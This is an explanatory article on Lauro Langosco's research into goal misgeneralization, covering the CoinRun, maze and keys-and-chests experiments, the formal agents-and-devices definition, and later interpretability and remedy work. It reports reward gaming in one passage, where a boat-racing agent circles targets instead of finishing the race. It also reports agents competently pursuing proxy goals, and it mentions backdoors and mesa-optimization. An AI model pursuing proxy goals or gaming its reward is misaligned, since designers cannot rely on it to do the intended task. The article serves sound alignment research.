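# Lauro Langosco and goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning

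## Who is Lauro Langosco, and what problem did he take up?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. Researchers trained an agent to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as competently as before. It had learned to run right, and nothing in training had distinguished that from learning to get the coin.

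Lauro Langosco, who also publishes as Lauro Langosco di Langosco, is an AI safety researcher who worked in David Krueger's group at the University of Cambridge. He is first author of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which he wrote with Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey, Jacob Pfau, Laurent Orseau and Krueger. That paper and a 2021 preprint by much the same team contain the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

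### Rewards, policies and proxies

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward. In CoinRun, the agent earns reward by touching the coin. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes (here, the pixels on the screen) to what it does. Each agent in these experiments was a neural network with two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates help train the actor but do not select actions, so the two outputs can in principle favor different things.

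Machine learning systems often do badly in out-of-distribution situations, which differ systematically from those in training. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of an image classifier trained on photographs of cows in Alpine pastures, which typically fails to recognize a cow on a beach. Their reinforcement learning examples include a factory controller that is trained on episodes of fixed length and then deployed in a plant where the episode never ends and the readings slowly drift.

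The 2021 preprint defined the new failure using two objectives. The intended objective, $R$, is the reward the designers used in training. The behavioral objective, $R'$, is the reward the agent appears to optimize, judging by its behavior. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if some aspect of the environment changes after training and the agent then earns little of $R$ because it keeps capably pursuing a different $R'$.

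"Appears to optimize" needs a stricter definition, because for any behavior one can write down a reward that gives 1 for doing exactly that and 0 for anything else. By that standard, even an agent that flails at random has a goal. Koch and colleagues ruled this out by borrowing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it will do. Describing the CoinRun agent as heading for the end of the level predicts its path quite well, even in levels it has never encountered, and the description can hold whether or not the network explicitly represents the end of the level. In the preprint, Koch and colleagues left the notion informal and called for a more rigorous one, and the 2022 paper includes an attempt at it.

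A proxy is something that correlates with the intended objective in training but may not elsewhere. Human evolution is the usual example. Natural selection favors leaving descendants, but people mostly pursue things like food, friendship and love, which correlated with having descendants in the ancestral environment. An appetite for high-calorie food was useful then but now often leads to obesity.

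Koch and colleagues proposed three necessary conditions for an agent to end up with a proxy. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves. Second, some proxy must correlate closely with the reward in training. Third, the proxy and the reward must diverge in the new environment. They argued that almost every realistic task meets the first two conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the training data equally well.

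Drawing on earlier theoretical work, they also listed features that might make an agent more likely to learn a proxy instead of the true reward. The proxy may be simpler, it may give reward often where the true reward is rare, or it may be easy to predict where the true reward is hard to compute. In the last case, a larger model might do better because it can represent the harder target. These were mostly hypotheses. They illustrated a few kinds of proxy in the preprint's experiments and left for later work the question of which kinds agents tend to learn.

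If the coin and the end of the level always coincide in training, the agent can't tell from its rewards which one matters. Koch and colleagues granted that expecting it to pursue the coin may therefore seem unreasonable, but answered that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. They compared it to inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out an agent's reward by watching it act, where Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had noted that infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behavior. Here the agent must do the inferring, from a history of situations and rewards. Even if the agent's mistake is excusable, it is still a problem for designers, who will rarely know every proxy that fits the training data.

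### What goal misgeneralization is not

The more familiar way to fail out-of-distribution is a capability generalization failure, in which the agent does nothing competent. In the slides for their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrated this by changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's screen. An agent that can no longer make sense of its observations stops playing well, rather than heading for the wrong place. Rohin Shah and colleagues made the same distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which excludes cases where the model "breaks" or acts randomly.

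The distinction matters because the two failures can have different consequences. An incompetent agent causes accidents, such as a self-driving car that fails to brake. Koch and colleagues argued that an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective can steer toward arbitrarily bad outcomes, and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Accidents can be terrible too, so the argument is best read as one about trends. Greater skill should make accidents rarer, but it makes a misdirected agent more effective. The argument concerns powerful systems, so small video games cannot test it. Koch and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that their experiments showed that agents can competently pursue the wrong objective, but did not prove that they will do so in problems of interest.

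The boundary is also not perfectly sharp. One could argue that the CoinRun agent lacks a capability, chasing coins. In 2021, Langosco and his coauthors thought it more natural to say that the agent had a robust ability to navigate levels but a goal that failed to carry over, and most readers will probably agree. But they acknowledged that a better classification might replace theirs.

Reward misspecification is a different failure, in which the reward does not capture what the designer wanted. In a well-known case, a boat-racing agent at OpenAI earned more points by circling to hit targets than by finishing the race. The two failures can be distinguished in practice by looking at the agent's score. The boat scored highly because its reward was badly chosen, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly after the coin moved, even though its reward was correct. A perfect reward function would therefore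 not by itself prevent goal misgeneralization.

The last related concept is mesa-optimization, the hypothesized case in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. For some tasks, such as chess, the simplest good solution may be to search through possible moves and evaluate them, so training might produce a network that does this with an evaluation that differs from the designer's. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective would be a special case of goal misgeneralization. But goal misgeneralization doesn't require mesa-optimization, since an agent can run to the right out of something closer to habit than search. The two ideas developed together and people still confuse them, but Langosco and his coauthors state that their 2022 paper neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization.

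### How the idea got its name

Informal discussion of the problem goes back to 2016. In 2018 Jan Leike, Krueger and others described a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward a model was trained on and the one its behavior seems to serve. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, influenced the later work most. It introduced mesa-optimization and raised the question of how to ensure that a learned objective matches the training objective. Koch and colleagues called it their main inspiration.

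Also in 2019, Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, separated two kinds of robustness that researchers had usually treated as one. A model can fail to generalize capably, or it can generalize capably but pursue a different objective. This distinction didn't depend on any claim about what goes on inside the network, which made the problem much easier to test. In 2020, Hubinger named the second kind of robustness "objective robustness". By then, Matthew Barnett had proposed an experiment using a game with keys and chests, and Hubinger had proposed one using mazes. As far as the 2021 team knew, nobody had yet demonstrated the failure empirically.

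The team's preprint called the problem an "objective robustness failure". They avoided the obvious alternative, "inner alignment", because many readers associated it with mesa-optimization, and the team did not want to suggest they had found an example of that. Rohin Shah, who had advised the project from early on along with Hubinger, proposed the current name, "goal misgeneralization". It fits his preference for describing the problem in terms of how models generalize, and it also names the failure directly rather than a desirable property the agent lacks.

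### Langosco's route to the problem

Langosco's other 2021 paper, *Neural Variational Gradient Descent* (Langosco di Langosco, Fortuin and Strathmann, 2021), is about Bayesian inference rather than goals. It lists his affiliation as ETH Zurich. Bayesian inference aims to find the whole range of parameter values that fit the data, each weighted by its plausibility, rather than only the best one. One approach starts with a cloud of sample points and moves them step by step until their spread matches those weights. An established version requires the user to choose a kernel, a mathematical function that governs how the points influence one another, and a poor choice gives poor results. Langosco and his colleagues replaced the kernel with a small neural network that learns, as the procedure runs, which way each point should move.

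The paper reports mixed results. The method did well on a two-dimensional, funnel-shaped test distribution and about as well as competing methods on a standard regression task. It converged more slowly than both comparison methods when fitting a Bayesian neural network to images of handwritten digits.

The goal misgeneralization project came out of AI Safety Camp, a program in which people try out safety research in teams. The camp's organizers brought Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Sharkey and James Le together in 2021. The camp and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded the work. Koch and Langosco had each proposed the idea independently, and Sharkey conceived the CoinRun demonstration, which has become the best-known part of the research. The preprint listed Koch first and marked Koch and Langosco as equal contributors. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning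 in 2022 listed Langosco first and marked Sharkey as an equal contributor too. It also added Orseau and Krueger as authors and no longer listed Le.

Krueger joined only after the first preprint, by which time the question, the basic distinction and the first experiments were already in place. The 2022 paper is nonetheless often associated with the Cambridge group. The order of names on the paper doesn't indicate who had the idea, either.

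Langosco's later publications are mostly collaborative. *Lauro Langosco di Langosco*, a page in a database of computer science authors, lists at least seven papers between 2021 and 2024. They include a study of grokking (when some neural networks start to generalize only after a delay) and two multi-author surveys, one on the limits of training models from human feedback and one on open problems in the safety of large language models.

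Langosco also helped decide which safety research got funded. He worked for the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI. In 2022 it awarded about 250 grants, worth some $10 million. Langosco and eight others wrote the post in which the fund's grantmakers invited questions from the public (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*). In *All of Lauro Langosco's Comments + Replies*, he described the job as part-time and said he would gladly fund promising proposals for AI governance research but did not see much low-hanging fruit. The fund shut down in 2026 after its managers decided to step back, according to the EA Forum's *Long-Term Future Fund* entry.

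### Krueger's group

The same fund had helped start the group in which Langosco worked. Krueger had recently received a faculty post in Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, fund manager Adam Gleave explained why the fund had made a grant of up to $200,000 for students and computing. The lab had roughly two graphics processors per student, scattered over many small machines. International students had few other sources of money, and Krueger's offer had come after many funding deadlines had passed.

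Gleave's larger reason for supporting the grant was that, in his view, only one academic lab, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. Students interested in the subject often ended up in labs that worked on something else, and Gleave estimated that training in a safety-focused lab would save a graduate six months to a year of catching up. He hoped, with less confidence, that such labs would also draw in researchers from outside the effective altruism community, which had supplied much of the field until then. He would have been more excited about a lab at Stanford or MIT, and he judged that the grant "(barely) clears the bar" on its expected short-term impact alone.

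Krueger says he aims to reduce the risk that out-of-control AI causes human extinction. He listed among his interests reward modeling, the alignment of foundation models (large general-purpose models), and how deep learning systems learn and generalize, a topic that covers goal misgeneralization. In his profile on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, he wrote that technical research "may play an important role, but is unlikely to play a decisive one", and he described advanced AI as a problem of global coordination. The *David Krueger* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists governance, outreach and advocacy alongside his technical work.

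The group became known as the Krueger AI Safety Lab. Fazl Barez, an interpretability researcher at Oxford, was an affiliate, according to the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* page. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* page lists "Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models", with Langosco as first author and Neel Alex, William Baker, David Quarel and Herbie Bradley among his co-authors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Mila also lists the survey of open problems in language model safety, which has Usman Anwar as first author and Langosco among its more than 40 authors.

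Krueger left Cambridge in 2024 for the University of Montreal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute where he had done his graduate work with Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville. He now supervises doctoral students there. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform and organize the public about the risks of AI.

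## What did the 2022 experiments show?

Langosco and his coauthors trained agents on modified versions of games from Procgen, a set of 16 video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level at random, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a few routes. Procgen's designers built it to produce and measure skills that carry over to new levels, which made it a fairly demanding place to look for goal misgeneralization.

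Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly nudges the policy toward actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated. Unless otherwise stated, they trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The networks had no memory, so they chose each action from the current screen alone. The agents never saw the test setting during training, except in experiments that deliberately varied the training levels, and they did not learn further during testing. The behavior was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

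### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, which is older than Procgen, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how far agents memorize their training levels. They put the coin at the far right of every level and made it the only source of reward, so the proxy was already present in a widely used benchmark. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on that arrangement, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, and then moved the coin to a random reachable spot for the test.

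The agent's rate of missing the moved coin is harder to interpret than the videos suggest, because the coin often lies on the agent's route to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than that, even when it had only ever seen coins at the end of the level. The coin therefore seems to have influenced the agent slightly, so saying that the agent "ignores the coin" is a little too strong.

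In a later replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) retrained the *CoinRun* agent and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude baseline that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. They thought the trained agent might have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava, which would let it travel further and bump into more coins. When they watched it play, they saw it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Their baseline differs from the one in the 2022 paper, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. In both studies, though, an agent that is not aiming for the coin collects it quite often, so the success rate alone is weak evidence of what the agent is pursuing.

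Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. The levels had always varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but goal misgeneralization decreased only when the coin was no longer always at the end of the level.

The team had first described this experiment in a 2021 forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, by Langosco and a co-author with the username jbkjr. A commenter, adamShimi, read the graph as showing that 2% randomization cut the failures to about a third, and noticed that capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, became more frequent as more coins moved. adamShimi suggested that the agent may have seen enough moved coins to attempt something harder than running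 right, but not enough to do it well, though nobody in the thread tested this.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that standard training remains vulnerable to goal misgeneralization when levels that separate the proxy from the goal are rare enough, so 2% is not a general threshold. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that scattering coins over only the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

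### Mazes, keys and chests

In the first maze experiment, the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese, which Procgen normally places at random. Langosco and colleagues fixed the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they restored the random placement for the test, the agent still went to the corner.

They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agent did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since heading for the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

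This failure is much harder to correct than the one in CoinRun, and the paper doesn't establish why. One possibility is that heading for the corner still works well when the cheese is near it, whereas an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level loses reward. But Shah and colleagues' agent learned to pursue coins from only modest variation near the end of the level, so this can't fully explain the difference. In the 2021 thread, adamShimi suggested that a proxy might be easier to correct when it is not much simpler than the intended goal, but recognized that CoinRun seems to be evidence against this, since "move right" is far simpler than "find the coin" and a few examples were still enough to correct it.

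The second maze experiment removed location as a clue. The agent was trained to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then tested on a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered, so the paper calls the result goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. The experiment is better evidence that inductive bias resolves such ambiguities, and that it can do so quite consistently.

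Keys and Chests is also a maze. The agent picks up keys, each chest it opens uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. At test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

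Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This case differs from CoinRun because keys were never a perfect stand-in for reward, even in training. The agent needed keys to earn reward, but it kept collecting them after more keys had stopped being useful. The evidence for a specific goal is also weaker here. adamShimi asked whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would describe the behavior equally well, and it might for the many episodes where the agent eventually goes to the chests. Under that description, the agent has the right final goal but follows a wasteful plan, so it takes longer and earns less time-discounted reward.

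### What the actor and the critic learned

If an agent runs past a coin, the critic might have learned that coins are valuable while the actor failed to act on it, or the critic might have learned the wrong thing too. The actor and critic outputs both come from a shared network.

Earlier work had suggested that the critic did respond to coins. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a network's output, and found internal features that responded to particular objects. One responded to coins, and the critic's estimate appeared to depend on it. They also had some evidence that such features affected behavior. When they edited the network so that it could not detect buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37%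 to 12.76%.

The 2021 team put Hilton's published agent into levels with moved coins, and the agent ran past the coins as the team's own had. They then applied Hilton's tools to those levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and no single feature detected coins regardless of context. Several features did not separate coins from buzzsaws or colored ground. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive.

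Hilton replied in the comments. He had "no doubt" that the end of the level, not the coin, was the better description of what the agent was after, but he raised four points about the interpretability work:

- His agent had learned on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. The test was therefore further from the agent's training than the team had realized.
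- The team had used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effect on the critic. A coin feature might still have had some effect, but too little to be chosen.
- A weaker effect could mean that the network detected the coin less strongly, or that it detected the coin and gave it less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture.
- The method illustrates each feature with its most extreme examples. Coins could fill those examples even if the feature gave coins only a small weight.

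In a more direct test in the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of CoinRun levels and from beyond the end, with and without a visible coin, and compared the critic's average estimates. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This test avoids most of Hilton's objections because it doesn't depend on picking out features inside the network. Attribution maps were less decisive. They highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat.

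So the critic had also learned a proxy, apparently the wall. To test whether the actor had learned the same proxy, the team made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent passed through and kept moving to the right every time it reached the wall (n=114). In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around the 35th time step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going.

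The actor had therefore learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the actor's rule "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", so fixing the critic may not be enough. Even if the critic had learned the true value of the coin, the actor could still have picked up a simpler rule that agreed with it in training. The space beyond the wall was new to both, so the test shows how they diverge there but does not necessarily show that they disagree in ordinary levels. It does distinguish between two descriptions of the agent's goal that had fitted every earlier observation equally well.

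### A formal definition

All these experiments rely on an observer's judgment that the agent is pursuing something. Langosco et al. try to replace that judgment with a calculation, using a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method describes a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs by a rule, or as an agent, which acts to achieve an objective. The better description is the one that predicts the system's behavior better, after allowing for the number of possible descriptions of each kind. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, while a thermostat is a borderline case. A network that plays Go well is easier to predict as an agent trying to win, even if it reacts to each position without searching ahead.

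Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. Langosco and colleagues define two mixtures, which average over all the objectives $R$ and all the devices $d$ under consideration:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities, assigned before seeing the behavior. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward on the intended objective in the test environment and its behavior there is more probable under a mixture of goal-seekers than under a mixture of simple rules, meaning that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories.

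The priors address the problem that a reward can be invented to fit any behavior. A reward tailored to one exact sequence of moves is one of a vast number of such rewards, so it either gets a tiny weight or is left off the list of objectives. Individual devices also get little weight. Orseau and colleagues' experiment had four possible goals and about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices, so even a device that fit a path perfectly would have a tiny share of the prior.

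The team checked the definition in a 20 by 20 grid where a system can move up, down, left or right. Each possible objective was to reach a particular accessible square, or to reach the displayed goal wherever it was. All objectives had equal weight, and the calculation allowed for agents that sometimes choose a wrong move. A device's only input was the kind of square in front of it. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a path came from an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$. In the results below, a smaller negative log probability means a better fit.

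| Type of path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the misgeneralization case, the system took the shortest path to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. That path had a negative log probability (using natural logarithms) of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so it was about 8 million times more probable under the agent mixture. In the capability failure, the system moved at random for 50 steps unless it came across a memorized route, which it then followed. Neither mixture predicted this behavior well. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of about 69, and the device mixture did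 roughly as well as that, while the agent mixture did slightly worse. The resulting odds are about 14 to 1 against an agent.

The misgeneralizing and robust paths correctly get the same probability, 0.9999, because both head efficiently for a square. They differ in the reward they earn. The calculation can also rank the candidate objectives by how well each explains the path, which is a formal way of asking what goal the agent is pursuing.

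This check is limited because the researchers scripted all four kinds of path to match the cases they had in mind, and no trained network produced any of them. The table shows that the formula can separate clear examples in a small grid, but nobody ran it on the CoinRun agent, so the evidence for that agent's goal still comes from the behavioral tests. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also note that some systems, such as groups of interacting agents, don't fit naturally into either category.

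### Why agents learn proxies

The 2022 paper condenses the preprint's three conditions for goal misgeneralization into two: training is diverse enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy diverges from the intended objective at test time.

The first condition can require a lot of diversity, as Hilton and colleagues found in CoinRun. Their agents completed nearly every training level however few there were, but agents trained on 100 levels completed only about 63% of new ones, compared with about 99% for agents trained on 100,000. The second condition follows from the agent's success in training, which it would not have had unless whatever it was pursuing correlated with reward there.

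An agent that meets both conditions could still learn the intended objective. As in the preprint, Langosco and colleagues expect inductive bias to determine which objective the agent learns, and often to favor a proxy that is simpler or denser (encountered more often) than the reward. The proxy in CoinRun is simpler, because moving right takes much the same action at every step, while pursuing a coin requires finding it on the screen and working out how to reach it. The proxy in Keys and Chests is denser, because the agent has to pick up a key before it can open any chest, so it can pursue keys earlier and more often.

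These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them directly. The researchers proposed them after seeing what the agents did, and no experiment varied only a proxy's simplicity or density. The evidence on diversity is stronger, because the researchers changed the training levels and found that the failure decreased. They therefore claim only a "partial characterization" of the causes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses more than 100 training pipelines to examine the broader question of whether one can predict an agent's behavior in new environments from how it was trained.

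## How have later researchers tested, explained and used the result?

The formal definition in Langosco's 2022 paper covers only reinforcement learning. Later that year Rohin Shah and six colleagues at DeepMind published *Goal Misgeneralization*, which extends the idea to any system that learns from data. Like Langosco's team, they expect inductive bias to influence which goal a model learns, but they add that chance could also play a part, for example through the random numbers used to initialize a network.

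Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended goal in the test setting, but its behavior there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

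Unlike the agents-and-devices definition, this one requires the model to be capable of the intended goal. If an agent has lost that ability, its failure counts as a capability failure, even if it purposefully pursues a different goal. The definition also replaces the probability calculation with a judgment about whether behavior can be viewed as performing a task. That makes it easier to apply to large models, but it removes the priors that limited the attribution of invented goals. Shah and colleagues partly compensate by requiring their examples to involve a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the maximum.

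Their most striking example involves an agent that nobody designed to fail. Another team had trained it to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. It was rewarded for entering the correct next sphere and penalized for entering a wrong one. Sometimes a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order and then dropped out at random, so the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. In testing, the researchers paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skillfully past the obstacles, repeatedly incurred penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a capability failure.

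Shah and colleagues designed most of their other examples to show goal misgeneralization, and they acknowledge that such examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice.

### Why the agents behave as they do

The 2022 maze agent that had learned to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them over more than 10 million episodes. They found that in the original setup, shrinking the screen to the size the agent sees made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time, so some of the preference may have been for whatever was visible. They then built a simpler version without this problem, using small mazes and pure colors, and the preference for the yellow gem remained.

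A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed used in training. On plain black backgrounds, roughly half the agents chose a red line over a green one, and the rest chose the green line. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). The apparent preference for color over shape therefore came largely, but not entirely, from which color channel an agent happened to learn to detect.

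Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing even a dozen trained agents can therefore miss behavior that the same training procedure sometimes produces.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the 2022 agents. During its training, the cheese had always been in the 5 by 5 region at the top right of the maze. They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and found that it pursued several goals depending on context. It reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice, predicted the agent's destination with 82.4% accuracy,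 compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. One could also describe this behavior as pursuing a single goal that trades off cheese against corner, and the behavioral data alone can't show which description is better.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through the network track where the cheese is. Replacing these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the agent to a location of their choosing by editing one of the layer's 32,768 values, although distant parts of the maze were harder to target.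 Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways they didn't find. At least in this agent, then, goal misgeneralization wasn't caused by an inability to detect the cheese.

Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict such preferences from training history in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors, most of them on one goal and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a single score per agent, and for 89.73% of held-out pairs these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of the 2022 result, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

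Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent's values depend on ten numbers, $w$. An object with features $\phi$ has value $\phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature and how it confuses features with one another. Training raises the value of the goal object $\phi^{(g)}$ until it reaches a target, $1/\tau$. If $w$ starts at zero, the value of any other object $\phi'$ becomes

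$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^{2}}.$$

An object gains value to the extent that the network represents it as similar to the goal. A second stage of training changes $w$ just enough to bring the new goal's value to the target, so much of what the network learned in the first stage can remain. If the two goals share a feature, the new goal already has some value, so its other features gain less.

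The model has 57 fitted constants, shared across an expanded set of 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. This is probably the best evidence so far that goal generalization is predictable. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a concern given how much seeds mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

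### Is it a new problem, and is it about goals?

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goal misgeneralization resembles ordinary reliance on spurious features. Image classifiers have confused wolves with huskies because of snow in the background, and an agent that runs right in CoinRun seems to make the same kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as a distinct subset of such failures, in which behavior stays coherent and can therefore do more harm. For example, the agent that followed the anti-expert did worse than a random one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds that the shortcut is a reward function rather than a fixed way of acting.

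The skeptic seems largely right about the cause. The color-channel result is a clear example of a spurious feature, and varying the training data helps with both spurious features and goal misgeneralization. The reply is stronger on consequences, because an agent that relies on a proxy can overcome a series of obstacles to reach the wrong place, whereas a classifier that relies on snow gives a wrong label.

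Another objection is that "goal" only redescribes what the agent does. Like Koch and colleagues, Shah and colleagues largely accept this and don't require the model to represent a goal internally. But Brown and Young's scores suggest that describing agents by their goals can predict what they do in new situations. The channels that Mini and colleagues found are stronger evidence of an internal goal, because changing them redirects the agent. However, those channels track the cheese, which is the intended goal. Nobody has found a comparable representation of the corner, so the wrong goal might still be little more than a tendency to move up and right.

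### Attempted remedies

To remedy goal misgeneralization by varying the training levels, designers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that anticipating all the relevant ones is very hard.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a large language model (LLM), GPT-4, to identify and counteract goal misgeneralization. They trained a maze agent with the cheese near the upper right corner and paused training two-thirds of the way through its 75 million steps. They then showed GPT-4 some of the agent's runs and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified the confusion between the cheese and its location. The researchers next ran the agent in mazes with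 randomly placed cheese and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, which replaced the game's reward for the rest of the agent's training on the original mazes.

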